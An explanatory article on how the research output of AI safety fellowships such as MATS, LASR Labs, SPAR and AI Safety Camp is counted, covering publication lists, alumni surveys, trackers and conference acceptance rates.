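# Measuring the research output of AI safety fellowships

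## What AI safety fellowships are and how their research gets published

AI safety fellowships are short research programs, usually about three months long, in which people early in a research career work on a project under a mentor. The mentor is a more experienced researcher who proposes or supervises the project. Projects concern the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and might study how to test a model for dangerous abilities or how governments could regulate the companies that build such models. Some programs call their fellows scholars, participants or mentees. The host organization is the laboratory, institute or university that employs the mentor or houses the project.

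The programs have grown fast. MATS, one of the best known, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in its first full-scale cohort in summer 2022. MATS's *Summer 2026* puts that summer's cohort at 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It is very hard to show that a fellowship has made AI safer, so programs mostly report their fellows' papers, conference acceptances, forum posts and citations.

### A project at MATS, from application to extension

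MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its winter 2027 cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April, and admission begins the previous August. Applicants first complete a general application with two long written answers, the names of two referees and a twenty-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental work then take one or two standardized assessments of their research taste and technical skill, and the coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. Those who pass apply to streams, which are research agendas under one or more mentors. Mentors often add their own interviews and work tests. Mentors then rank applicants, and applicants rank streams. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* outlines the matching process that turns the two rankings into a single offer. Because the people admitted have already passed several tests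 of the abilities that produce papers, it is difficult to say how much of their output the program caused.

MATS fellows work forty hours a week for twelve weeks. According to a guide for applicants that MATS published in January 2026, most have an independent project and agree on its scope with their mentor in the early weeks. Mentors must give each fellow at least an hour a week, and some give much more. Each fellow also has a research manager, a member of MATS's staff who follows the project, helps when it stalls and can assist with a conference submission. Around the middle of the program, the fellow writes a plan. MATS says the plan covers the project's threat model (how harm might come about), theory of change (how the research would help prevent that harm) and deliverables. At the end, the fellow presents the work at a symposium, usually with a poster. Neither the plan nor the presentation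 is a publication, and an older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* said only that a project "may result in a paper submission or blog post".

After the main program, selected fellows can continue their funded work in an extension, which at MATS lasts six or twelve months. Selection is based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply for an extension. According to MATS's guide, about 75% of all fellows continue, and the extension makes up roughly 60% of the time that fellows spend in the program. These figures are consistent, since if three in four fellows stay for another 26 weeks, the extension adds an average of 19.5 weeks per fellow to the original 12, or 62% of the total. If those same fellows stayed for a year, the share would be 76%. "Three months" therefore understates the work behind many MATS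 papers, and a comparison with a program that has no extension should allow for this.

### Individual mentorship, team papers and part-time projects

MATS is built around individual fellows and their mentors. Each fellow normally has their own project, though fellows may collaborate within a stream, and mentors differ in how closely they direct the work. Several streams belong to an organization's research group. MATS names Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research among the groups that took fellows in summer 2026. These streams give fellows access to people and problems they could hardly reach alone, but a fellow's project can also be close to work the host was already doing. MATS does not prescribe a form for the result, so one fellow may finish with a conference submission and another with a forum post or a negative finding that nobody writes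 up.

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) requires every team of fellows to write an academic-style paper. Fellows work full time and in person in London for thirteen weeks, in teams of three or four. They do not apply to a particular supervisor. During an opening "week 0", they study a handful of candidate projects and state their preferences, and the organizers then form the teams. The teams spend the remaining twelve weeks writing their papers and submitting them as preprints or to workshops or conferences. LASR Labs recommends itself to people who want a program "structured end to end" around getting a paper written and submitted. Nearly every fellow should therefore end up as an author of a paper. But each paper takes the full-time work of three or four people, so LASR will look less productive if measured by papers per fellow than by the number of fellows with a paper.

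SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is remote and part-time. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and ran for three months from 16 February. SPAR asked fellows on a typical project to work 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over thirteen weeks, compared with 480 hours for a full-time fellow at MATS. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*. They propose the projects, and each may manage a team of fellows, many of whom have never done research before. In an earlier call for applications, SPAR said that part of the program's added value is that mentors can produce more research with a team's help. The round ends with an online Demo Day of posters and talks. SPAR says that most projects lead to a published paper or a preprint, and that many mentors and fellows keep working together after the round, when some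 of those publications appear.

### From forum post to main track

In machine learning, conferences are generally more prestigious places to publish than journals. The largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Fellows can make their work public well before a conference accepts it. The quickest way is to post it without peer review on a forum such as LessWrong, which many AI safety researchers read. A preprint is a paper posted publicly without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. A workshop paper is one accepted by a smaller meeting attached to a conference, usually after a lighter review. A main-track paper has passed the conference's own full review and appears in its proceedings.

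The dates of one LASR project give an idea of how quickly work can pass through these stages. According to LASR Labs' announcement, the spring 2025 program ran from 10 February to 9 May. One team of four trained activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state, to flag conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. In a June preprint, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reported that the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models set to the same task, with roughly a millionth of the computation. On 19 July McKenzie gave a fifteen-minute talk on the work at an ICML workshop. Two days later it appeared on LessWrong under the same title, credited to Arrrlex, williambankes and colleagues (2025), since two of the fellows post there under usernames. McKenzie and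 colleagues then published it in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, which met in December.

The last step came about seven months after the program ended, which was quick, and the program aims for a submitted paper within its thirteen weeks. Conferences review papers in batches after a fixed deadline. In recent years NeurIPS has taken submissions in May and met in December, so a fellow who finishes in April has a few weeks to make the deadline, while one who finishes in August must wait or submit to another conference. Reviewers then need months, and when they reject a paper, the authors usually revise it and submit it elsewhere. Extensions delay publication further, because a fellow with six more months of funding has good reason to run more experiments before submitting. Anyone who counts main-track papers on the day a cohort finishes will find very few, and a recent cohort will look weaker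 than an older one even if its work is just as good.

### Who uses the figures

Programs cite their output figures when recruiting applicants, who have to decide where to apply and whether a program is worth three months or more of their time. MATS's announcement of its winter 2027 cohort has a "track record" section listing more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. LASR Labs has recommended its program to people hoping to publish in academia, citing its past acceptances, and Nawab (2026), recruiting for LASR on a mailing list for women in machine learning, cited a single cohort's acceptance rate at NeurIPS. Such numbers are of some use to applicants, but applicants would most like to know how a program would change their own prospects, and a program-wide total is weak evidence of that.

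Employers are assessing one person, so they care less about a program's total output than about the paper with that person's name on it. The programs encourage this. LASR Labs promises fellows a published result as evidence that they can do research, and SPAR has run a career fair alongside its Demo Day, attended by organizations including the evaluation group METR and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The fellow's own contribution matters a great deal to an employer, but a list of authors may not show it.

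A funder has to choose between paying for another cohort and spending the money on something else, such as salaries for researchers who are already trained. At MATS, the stipend alone is $19,200 per fellow for the twelve weeks, before housing, travel, computing and staff. The number of papers is only a starting point for the funder's decision, since the funder is paying for whatever would not have happened otherwise. Funders of individual fellows have also had mentors' endorsements to go on. When MATS fellows still had to raise the money for their own extensions midway through the program, MATS told them that funders would probably ask for the mentor's endorsement.

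Programs often have to decide early which fellowships to extend, which mentors to invite back and whether to change the program's design. MATS chooses its extension fellows based on a plan, a poster and a mentor's opinion, before most of the eventual papers exist.

### Four questions about one project

All these users look at the same numbers to answer different questions, which an invented project may help to distinguish. Suppose Leila joins a fellowship in January. Her mentor, who works at a university, already has the idea of testing whether a language model that reviews computer code can catch bugs planted on purpose. Leila writes 300 short programs with planted bugs and finds that the model misses 40% of the bugs. Tom, another fellow, joins in March and does the statistics. They put up a forum post in April and a preprint in June, with the mentor as third author. A workshop accepts the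 paper in July, and the main track of a large conference rejects it in September.

The fellowship produced a set of 300 test programs that other people can use and one study, which has appeared as a post, a preprint and a workshop paper. It can report three or four outputs if it counts every item, one if it counts distinct studies, and none if it counts only main-track papers. Anyone who knows which rule it used can check the count.

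**How good is the paper?** The workshop's reviewers liked it and the conference's reviewers did not. Perhaps the conference's reviewers found 300 programs too few, or thought that real attackers hide bugs more cleverly. Acceptances and citations reflect judgements that other people made for their own purposes. The direct method is to have someone competent read the paper, but this is a lot of work for a program with hundreds of papers. A paper's quality may also become clear only later. If a software company adopts Leila's test set two years from now, the study will have mattered more than its place of publication suggests.

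**What would have existed anyway?** The mentor had meant to give the idea to a doctoral student in the autumn. Without the fellowship, a similar paper would probably have come out some months later, so the program made this one appear sooner. It also freed the doctoral student to do something else, and Leila gave up whatever she would have done that spring, which might have included a paper of her own. The answer depends on which alternative one considers. If the program had merely rejected Leila, the next applicant would have taken her place and perhaps written much the same paper, but with no program, neither of them would have met the mentor. Nobody can observe either alternative, so any answer is an estimate.

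**Whose work was it?** The idea came from the mentor, most of the labour from Leila and the analysis from Tom, while the university provided the computers and the program paid the stipends. This question can have a different answer from the previous one, because Leila may have done nine-tenths of the work on a paper that would have existed without her, while the one indispensable person may have been the mentor, who gave it an hour a week. Real author lists only partly answer the question. The probes preprint has seven authors, and McKenzie and colleagues mark the four LASR fellows as equal contributors and list seven institutions. They explain the roles of the other three authors only in the forum version: one supervised the team, one gave additional guidance and one gave support. If each of the seven institutions listed the paper among its own results, adding up their totals would count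 it seven times.

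## Which works are counted, and how many fellows publish

To count its fellows' works, a program first has to decide what connects a work to the program. It could count anything with a fellow among the authors, or only work that fellows did during the program. It also needs a time window, because fellows keep writing after they leave, and some arrive with older papers about to come out. It has to choose which forms to count, from main-track papers to forum posts and code. And, as with Leila's study of planted bugs, it has to decide whether to count each version of a study separately or count the study once.

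A hypothetical cohort shows how much these choices matter. Ten fellows finish a program in April 2025, and the program counts their output at the end of 2026. Two fellows wrote a study together, which appeared as a forum post, then a preprint, then a main-track paper. Another two published one study as a forum post and a preprint. A fifth began a project in the program, finished it during the extension and published it as a preprint and a workshop paper. A sixth wrote one forum post, and a seventh released a code library. The eighth has one preprint, which she wrote with her university group before the program began. The last two published nothing. The two fellows with the main-track paper have also taken jobs, and each has published one more preprint with a new employer.

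| What the program counts | Total | Fellows with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of any work with a fellow among its authors | 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Any work with a fellow among its authors, once each | 8 | 8 of 10 |
| Papers and preprints with a fellow among their authors, once each | 6 | 6 of 10 |
| Papers and preprints from the program or its extension, once each | 3 | 5 of 10 |
| Workshop and main-track papers from the program or its extension | 2 | 3 of 10 |
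| Main-track papers from the program or its extension | 1 | 2 of 10 |

All of these totals are honest, but a program that reports 12 and one that reports 1 may have done the same work. An applicant who wants to know whether fellows finish papers would probably want the count of 3. A funder might also care about the two later preprints if the program launched the careers behind them, but it would then have to judge how much the program contributed to them. Merging the versions of a study lowers the total from 12 to 8 but doesn't change the number of fellows with a publication, so double counting doesn't affect the share of fellows who publish, though the other choices can.

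### MATS's research page

MATS publishes a list of research on its website that names each work's authors and, separately, its fellows, so an outsider can test these rules on it. One fellow among the authors is enough for a work to be listed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and 17 others, is listed because Tong was a fellow. *Uncovering Hidden Propensities in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* has six authors, four of whom MATS names as fellows. Each paper is one entry, however much of the work the fellows did.

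Authorship cannot be the only criterion for counting a work, however. MATS describes the list as projects that have "emerged from" the program, and by May 2026 it had 527 alumni, most of them working in AI safety. If the list included everything they had written since leaving, it would presumably be far longer than the 215 or so publications MATS claims. Someone at MATS must be judging which works belong to the program.

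Former fellows who become mentors make that judgement harder. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023 and has since mentored fellows at SPAR and MATS. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in the 5.0 cohort, later published *A is for Absorption* as a mentor at LASR Labs, according to MATS. If any work by a former fellow counted, MATS's total would include LASR's paper and any paper Panickssery wrote with a SPAR team.

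MATS is inconsistent about whether it lists Alex Cloud as a fellow. It names Cloud as one of four fellows on *Uncovering Hidden Propensities*. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, dated two months earlier, has seven authors, and MATS names three of them as fellows but not Cloud. Cloud is listed last, a position that in machine learning usually goes to a senior researcher. If Cloud is a former fellow who now mentors, MATS has treated "fellow" as a lifelong status in one entry and as a role on the project in the other. The difference may also be a mistake. Both papers have other fellows among their authors, so the total number of papers is the same either way, but a count of papers per fellow would change.

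*When the farm doesn't need its cattle* is an essay by Sanjana Iyer about how to distribute wealth once machines do most of the work. The "Fellows" field in its MATS entry is empty. Perhaps nobody filled it in, or perhaps Iyer was connected with MATS in some way other than as a fellow. The essay would be included in a count of all entries but not in a count of entries with a named fellow.

MATS also lists a website, *AI Futures Model* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a quantitative model for predicting when AI systems will reach superhuman abilities. Two of the four authors were fellows, so the link to the program is as strong as it is for most papers. But the website was not published through a conference or journal, and MATS shows no citation figure for it. Its authors can also revise it at any time. They describe it as the December 2025 version and as a follow-up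 to earlier models, so a strict counter would have to decide whether each new version is a new work.

Names and dates cause simpler problems. *Alignment Forecasting* has Chen Yueh-Han as its first author and John Chen as its fellow. These are presumably the same person, but a script that compared the two fields would find no fellow among the authors. On 23 November 2026, MATS already listed two papers dated 7 and 8 December, which may be the dates of a meeting where they were due to be presented. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* is dated 20 August 2023, but the abstract beside it reports results for LLaMA-3, which Meta released in April 2024. The date must belong to an early version of the paper and the abstract to a later one. To count what a cohort published within a year, a researcher would have to look up the real dates elsewhere.

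Two programs can also have an equal claim to the same work, so their totals can overlap. For example, Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and MATS features a study of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in blockchain contracts, which it calls a "MATS and Anthropic Fellows project".

### Lists and claims from other programs

AI Safety Camp, in which teams work under a project lead for about three months, keeps an open spreadsheet of its results and invites people to add to it. The spreadsheet covers the first nine editions and has 84 entries: 58 blog posts, 15 papers and 11 pieces of software. Five of the blog-post entries are placeholders for work still to come. Among the papers, two are drafts, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* appears twice with different lists of participants. That leaves 12 separate, finished papers, though two were still under review as of the last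 update to their entries. The total is therefore 84 if every entry counts, or 12 if only separate, finished papers do.

Several studies also appear in more than one form. A team in the fifth edition studied how an AI system can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. The spreadsheet has one row for their ICML paper, another for a pair of forum posts and a third, labelled "blog post", for a video on the subject by Robert Miles.

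In the spreadsheet's comments column, AI Safety Camp describes its contribution to each work in enough detail for readers to apply a stricter counting rule if they prefer one. One forum post's author estimates that about a quarter of the work on it took place at the camp. Another post, by Jan Kulveit, probably owed little to the camp directly. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* began at the first camp in early 2018 and appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, so a two-year window would have missed it. For a review of how weaker models can supervise stronger ones, the sheet lists the participants under three programs: AI Safety Camp, SPAR and another mentoring program called MARS.

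AI Safety Camp organized the results of its tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025, by project. They include papers, a lecture series, a course on legal liability for AI and a campaign whose members handed out flyers in San Francisco for three months. Some teams report only intermediate results or plans to publish. Listing results by project makes a single total harder to calculate, but unlike a list of works, it can include projects that produced nothing. Readers can therefore at least ask what share of projects led to a paper.

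SPAR says that "most" of its projects ended in a paper, but gives no number and no date by which the papers had appeared. In a round of 130 projects, "most" could mean 70 or 120.

The share of projects with a paper can also differ considerably from the share of fellows who worked on one. Suppose that six of ten projects have two fellows each and produce a paper, while the other four have six fellows each and produce none. Then 60% of projects have a paper, but only 12 of the 36 fellows (33%) worked on one. If only the four larger projects had produced papers, the share of projects would fall to 40%, but the share of fellows would rise to 67%. Some fellows on a project that produces a paper may also not become authors.

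### How MATS's totals have grown

MATS updates its totals whenever it recruits. The table follows them over about a year.

| Announcement | Works | Citations | People trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, call for the 9.0 cohort, autumn 2025 | 115+ "arXiv papers" | 5,200+ | 450+ |
| MATS, call for summer 2026, winter 2025–26 | 150+ papers | 7,400+ | 446 |
| MATS, guide for applicants, January 2026 | 160+ research papers | 7,800+ | over 500 |
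| MATS, call for autumn 2026, May 2026 | 200+ publications | 12,300+ | 527 |
| MATS, page for winter 2027, November 2026 | 215+ research publications | 17,000+ | not given |

MATS has changed what it counts. In autumn 2025 it counted papers on arXiv, a few months later it counted papers, and by May it counted publications, which could also include essays or websites. Part of the early rise from 115 to 150 may therefore come from a broader rule rather than new work, but MATS does not say which rule it used for any of the totals. The number of people trained also varies, going from "450+" to 446 and then, within weeks, to more than 500. The largest figure may include a cohort that was just starting.

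Between May and November 2026, the number of works rose by about 15, or 7 to 8%, while citations rose by about 4,700, or 38%. Fifteen new papers are unlikely to have received that many citations within six months, so most of the new citations were probably to works already on the list. A program's citation total can therefore grow even when it is publishing very little.

The choice of works also affects the citation total. Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, linked the figure of 7,800 citations to a profile on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, in an announcement on a mailing list for language researchers. The owner of a profile chooses which works it lists, and Google Scholar adds up their citations. If MATS added one highly cited paper with a doubtful connection to the program, the total could rise by hundreds.

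The share of fellows who publish has to be found by counting the fellows who have published, because the number of works per fellow can be higher or lower than that share. In May 2026 there were about 200 publications for 527 alumni, or 0.38 each, but this is not the share of alumni who had published. In the invented cohort, fellows wrote three papers during the program and its extension, or 0.3 per fellow, yet half the fellows had a paper because two of the papers had two fellows each. The share can also be lower than the number of works per fellow, since a few people who each write many papers can account for most of the total.

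### Asking the fellows

The publication rate is the share of fellows with at least one publication by a stated date. Programs can estimate it by surveying alumni. In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. MATS reported that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, so 68% is not the share who had published a paper.

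The survey does not establish what share of all alumni had published, because more than half of them did not answer. Seventy-two respondents at a response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not respond. About 49 respondents had published. If none of the nonrespondents had, the true rate would be 49 out of 157, or about 31%. If all of them had, it would be 134 out of 157, or about 85%. These bounds require no assumption about the nonrespondents. The gap between them, 54 percentage points, equals the share of alumni who did not respond, so a larger survey with the same response rate would leave it just as wide.

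Neither extreme is likely. Alumni who have published may be more willing to fill in a survey about their progress, which would put the true rate below 68%. If non-respondents had published at half the rate of respondents, for instance, the rate for all alumni would be about 50%. On the other hand, some of the most productive alumni may have been too busy to answer. MATS could narrow the bounds with little effort by looking up the publications of 20 randomly chosen non-respondents.

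### MATS's publication tracker

In principle, a program can avoid non-response by looking up every fellow's publications. MATS tracks its alumni's publications and citations, and *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives results for the 5.0 to 9.0 cohorts. It is one of 31 analyses in MATS (2026), which is dated 10 May 2026 and based on MATS's internal records. The front page is written in the first person but names no author.

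A cohort number ending in ".0" marks a main program, and one ending in ".1" marks the extension that follows it. MATS confirms this in its retrospective on "MATS 5.1", the extension that ran from April to July 2024. The tracker analysis lists each fellow only under their latest cohort. The 42 people under 6.0 are therefore only those summer 2024 fellows who took part in nothing later, and people who went on to the extension are under 6.1. The last column of the table combines the two groups.

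| Cohort | Main program only | Continued into the extension | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | none listed | 12 of 87 (14%) |

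The publication rate of MATS fellows falls from 77% in cohort 7 to 14% in cohort 9, mostly because later fellows have had less time to publish. MATS says that cohort 9 had had about six months and cohort 6 about two years. Cohort 9 may have had even less than six months, since MATS's winter programs begin in January and the analysis dates from May. Cohorts 8 and 9 also can't be compared directly, because the 21 people counted in cohort 8 are only those who did not continue to an extension, while the 87 in cohort 9 include everyone who would later do so. The right comparison for cohort 9 would be all of cohort 8 as it stood in autumn 2025.

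A fair comparison gives every cohort the same amount of time to publish. For example, it could measure the share of fellows who had a preprint within twelve months of starting, and leave out cohorts that started less than twelve months ago. This requires a reliable date for each publication, and the dates on MATS's research page are not reliable enough. Time since starting cannot explain all of the differences between cohorts, because cohort 5 has had the longest to publish and its rate is below those of cohorts 6 and 7. Cohort 5 has 51 people, so the gap could be chance, or the tracker may have missed some of their work.

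Cohorts also differ in who is admitted. In the analysis, a model using information from fellows' applications predicted moderately well who would later publish. Given one fellow who published and one who did not, the model ranked the one who published higher between 72 and 78% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because the model was tested on the same small groups of fellows it was fitted to. For cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores for an applicant's existing publication record contributed most to the prediction. If MATS admits a cohort with stronger records, that cohort's publication rate may therefore rise without any change in the program.

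The tracker has 584 entries, but the table covers only 382 people. Separate entries for the main program and the extension would explain most of the gap, because the 179 people listed under an extension would then appear twice, bringing the total to 561. For 9.0, one part of the analysis has 12 fellows with a publication and another has 13. More seriously, the analysis calls its outcome "post-program publications" but counts any fellow with at least one publication in the tracker, and it gives neither a start date nor a list of the types of publication it counts. A paper from the program itself probably counts, but it is unclear whether a forum post does.

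### What the extension does to the rates

In every cohort with an extension, the fellows who continued published more often than those who stopped. The gap is widest in cohort 6, at 94% against 62%. The extra months of funded work ought to help, but this 32-point gap doesn't isolate the extension's effect, because fellows were selected for it, partly on their mentors' endorsement. For the 5.1 extension, 50 fellows applied and 36 got in. A mentor is more likely to endorse a fellow whose project is going well, and such a fellow would have had a better chance of publishing even without the extension. Some fellows never apply, perhaps because they have a job waiting where they aren't expected to publish.

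The denominator also changes within the retrospective on 5.1. MATS reports that about 75% of the extension's 36 fellows published their results in some form, including forum posts and code. In the summary, 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of all the fellows, or about 15 people. Further down, 57% is the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper, which would be about 21 people. The tracker lists only 25 people under 5.1. Some of the missing eleven may have returned for a later cohort, which would move them to another row.

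A second survey offers a partial check on the tracker. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS received responses from 123 alumni, about a quarter of the 450 or more people it had trained by then. The analysis uses the 106 whose latest cohort was 4.0 or later. Because alumni chose whether to take part, its author expects successful and engaged alumni to be over-represented and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. The survey's publication rates should therefore be higher than the tracker's.

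Publication rates in the survey are mostly no higher than in the tracker. Cohort 5 is an exception, as all ten respondents had published, against 65% of fellows in the tracker. For cohort 6.0 the survey gives 64% and the tracker 62%, and for 7.0 both give 70%. The survey's figures are lower for 6.1 (83% against 94%) and 7.1 (75% against 80%). Across cohorts 5 to 8, 61 of 96 survey respondents (64%) said they had published, compared with 203 of 295 fellows (69%) in the tracker. The overall rates may be close partly because two errors cancel out. The survey probably drew the more successful alumni, which would raise its rates, but it took place more than half a year before the analysis of the tracker, when fewer papers had come out. The survey's analysis also treated missing answers as negative, which would lower its rates if anyone skipped the question about publications.

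The summer 2025 figures are the most interesting because the survey reached these fellows around the end of the main program. At that point, 6 of the 15 respondents under 8.0 had published, compared with 6 of the 18 under 8.1, who were going on to the extension. The extension group was if anything slightly behind, though with 33 respondents the difference could easily be chance. By the time of the tracker analysis, the fellows who continued were ahead, at 63% against 48%. One would expect this if the extra months of work helped, but also if mentors had picked out the projects with the most still to come.

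## What acceptance at a conference or a workshop shows

Anyone can post a preprint, so a high publication rate shows that fellows finish papers but not that the papers are good. When a conference accepts a paper, reviewers outside the program have read it and judged it worth presenting. The usefulness of their judgement to a funder or an applicant depends on what the reviewers were looking for and how much luck was involved.

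### What reviewers look for

At a main track, several volunteer reviewers read each paper without being told who wrote it. NeurIPS reviewers scored papers for quality, clarity, significance and originality, according to Paper Copilot's statistical summary of the conference, *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists ICLR's criteria as soundness, presentation and contribution, and its *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* shows that ICML's review form had separate sections on whether the evidence supports the claims, how the experiments are designed and how the paper relates to earlier work. None of these criteria is about making AI safer. The closest is significance, which reviewers will usually take to mean significance for machine learning.

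The authors then reply to the reviews, and an area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, weighs everything up. NeurIPS tells its area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* that their judgement "largely determines our program". For NeurIPS 2026, reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to read their papers, authors had five days in July to reply, and decisions were due on 24 September. Reviewers rarely rerun the experiments, so acceptance means that a few readers found the paper convincing as written, but seldom that anyone reproduced the result.

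Workshop organizers set their own standards for accepting papers. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals and lets the organizers of each issue their own call for papers, which is optional. NeurIPS's announced acceptance rates, between 21.5% and 25.4% depending on the city, are for workshop proposals, not for papers submitted to workshops. ICML and ICLR likewise report how many workshops they held in 2026 (44 and 40) but not how many papers those workshops rejected, so there is no official rate for judging an acceptance at a safety workshop. Many workshops welcome unfinished work, and their reviewers mainly check whether a paper is sound enough to be worth discussing. However, reviewers at a safety workshop may know the subject better than those assigned by a conference's main track.

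*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that accepts submissions all year, so a fellow who finishes in August can submit at once. Its reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A paper does not have to be highly original or important, so TMLR suits careful studies with modest or negative results. The journal also labels some accepted papers. According to TMLR's *Accepted papers*, a "Featured" paper is one that a leading conference would probably have chosen for a talk or other special attention, and a "Reproducibility" paper mainly repeats someone else's work.

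### Acceptance rates at the three conferences

| Conference | Main-track submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 31.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

The NeurIPS figures come from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). The ICLR figures come from a fact sheet (ICLR, 2026) and a retrospective on the review process (ICLR, 2026). The latest ICML totals come from ICML (2026), and the previous year's come from an official email that a participant quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*.

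ICML roughly doubled in size between 2025 and 2026. Submissions rose by 104% and accepted papers by 101%, so the acceptance rate hardly changed. The 2025 submissions exclude papers that the chairs rejected without review, and ICML does not say whether the 2026 figure does too, so the growth in submissions may be slightly overstated. A fellowship that had four papers accepted at ICML in 2025 and eight in 2026 would have doubled its count, but its share of the conference's accepted papers would have stayed about the same.

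The acceptance rate also depends on which papers are in the denominator. ICLR's 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions, but authors withdrew 5,042 of those, and only 13,763 received a decision. Among the papers with a decision, the rate was 38.9%. A fellowship can unintentionally raise its own acceptance rate in the same way, without producing better papers, if it leaves out papers that teams withdrew after harsh reviews.

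Paper Copilot's summary of NeurIPS 2025 shows an acceptance rate of 95% (5,275 of 5,526 submissions) because it is missing most of the rejected papers, which NeurIPS makes public only if the authors agree. A fellowship's website has a similar gap, since programs announce acceptances and seldom mention rejections.

### LASR Labs' record

LASR Labs reported in 2025 that four of its five teams from 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024. The 2024 papers included one on how language models could collude through hidden messages and one on how honest models can learn to cheat at a task. According to LASR Labs, NeurIPS accepted 50% of the spring 2025 cohort's papers. In a later call for applications, it cites three "main conference papers" at NeurIPS 2025, including one oral, and a best paper award at an ICML workshop.

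These results went from 80% to 100% and then down to 50%. The drop is not clear evidence of decline, because the 100% is for workshops and the 50% is probably for the conference itself, which is much harder to get into. LASR does not say how many of the four successful teams in 2023 were at ICLR, and that cohort did far better if it was three than if it was one. LASR's latest call also says that its papers have appeared at venues "including NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops", but it is unclear whether "workshops" applies to all three conferences or only to ICML.

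A paper at the main conference may not have been in the main track. In 2025, the main conference at NeurIPS also included a track for datasets and benchmarks and one for position papers, which argue for a point of view. NeurIPS (2025) reports that the position track received nearly 700 submissions, of which 496 remained after withdrawals and initial checks. McKenzie and colleagues' paper on activation probes was in the main track, but the other two LASR papers could have been in any of the three. In 2026 there are more routes. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers from journals, 64 of them from TMLR, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces another 16 from a challenge to reproduce published results. A fellow could present any of these at NeurIPS without having gone through the main track's review.

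The main track also has tiers. Paper Copilot counts 4,515 posters, 683 spotlights and 77 orals at NeurIPS 2025. About one submission in 280 became an oral, so LASR's oral is a rare distinction. A program that reports only "a NeurIPS paper" could mean an oral or a workshop poster about half-finished work. MCML (2026), a machine learning center in Munich, avoids some of this confusion by dividing its 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026 into 94 at the main conference and 16 at workshops. Fellowships could easily divide their own counts this way.

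LASR also doesn't say how many papers the spring 2025 cohort wrote or how many it submitted to NeurIPS. If all three NeurIPS papers came from that cohort, the 50% would mean three out of six. But LASR mentions the oral separately from the 50%, so one of the three may belong to an earlier cohort, and the 50% could then mean two out of four. If the cohort wrote six papers but submitted only four to NeurIPS, three acceptances would be half of its papers and three quarters of its submissions, and LASR would have reported the less flattering figure. A reader can't work out any rate from a total of three NeurIPS papers alone, because a program could reach that total by submitting three papers or thirty.

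### What six papers can show

Suppose that the spring 2025 cohort wrote six papers and sent them all to the main track, and that each had a 25% chance of acceptance, which is about average. The expected number of acceptances is 1.5. The binomial distribution gives a 17.8% chance of none, 35.6% of one, 29.7% of two and 16.9% of three or more. Six average papers would therefore do at least as well as LASR's about one time in six. With four papers, the chance of at least two acceptances is 26%.

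By the usual 95% standard, LASR's three acceptances out of six are compatible with any underlying chance of acceptance from about 12% to 88%, so its papers may be far better than the field's or somewhat worse. More papers would narrow this range quickly. If ten out of twenty were accepted, chance would be a poor explanation, because average papers would do that well only 1.4% of the time. At five or six papers a cohort, LASR would need four cohorts to reach twenty, and it would have to report the outcome of every paper.

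Programs also choose which cohort to advertise. A program with four average cohorts of six papers each has a 52% chance that at least one cohort has half its papers accepted. If the program advertises only that cohort, its announcement will look the same as one from a program whose papers are twice as likely to be accepted. This calculation assumes that papers are accepted or rejected independently. Papers from one cohort often share supervisors and staff, which probably makes very good and very bad cohorts more common than calculated.

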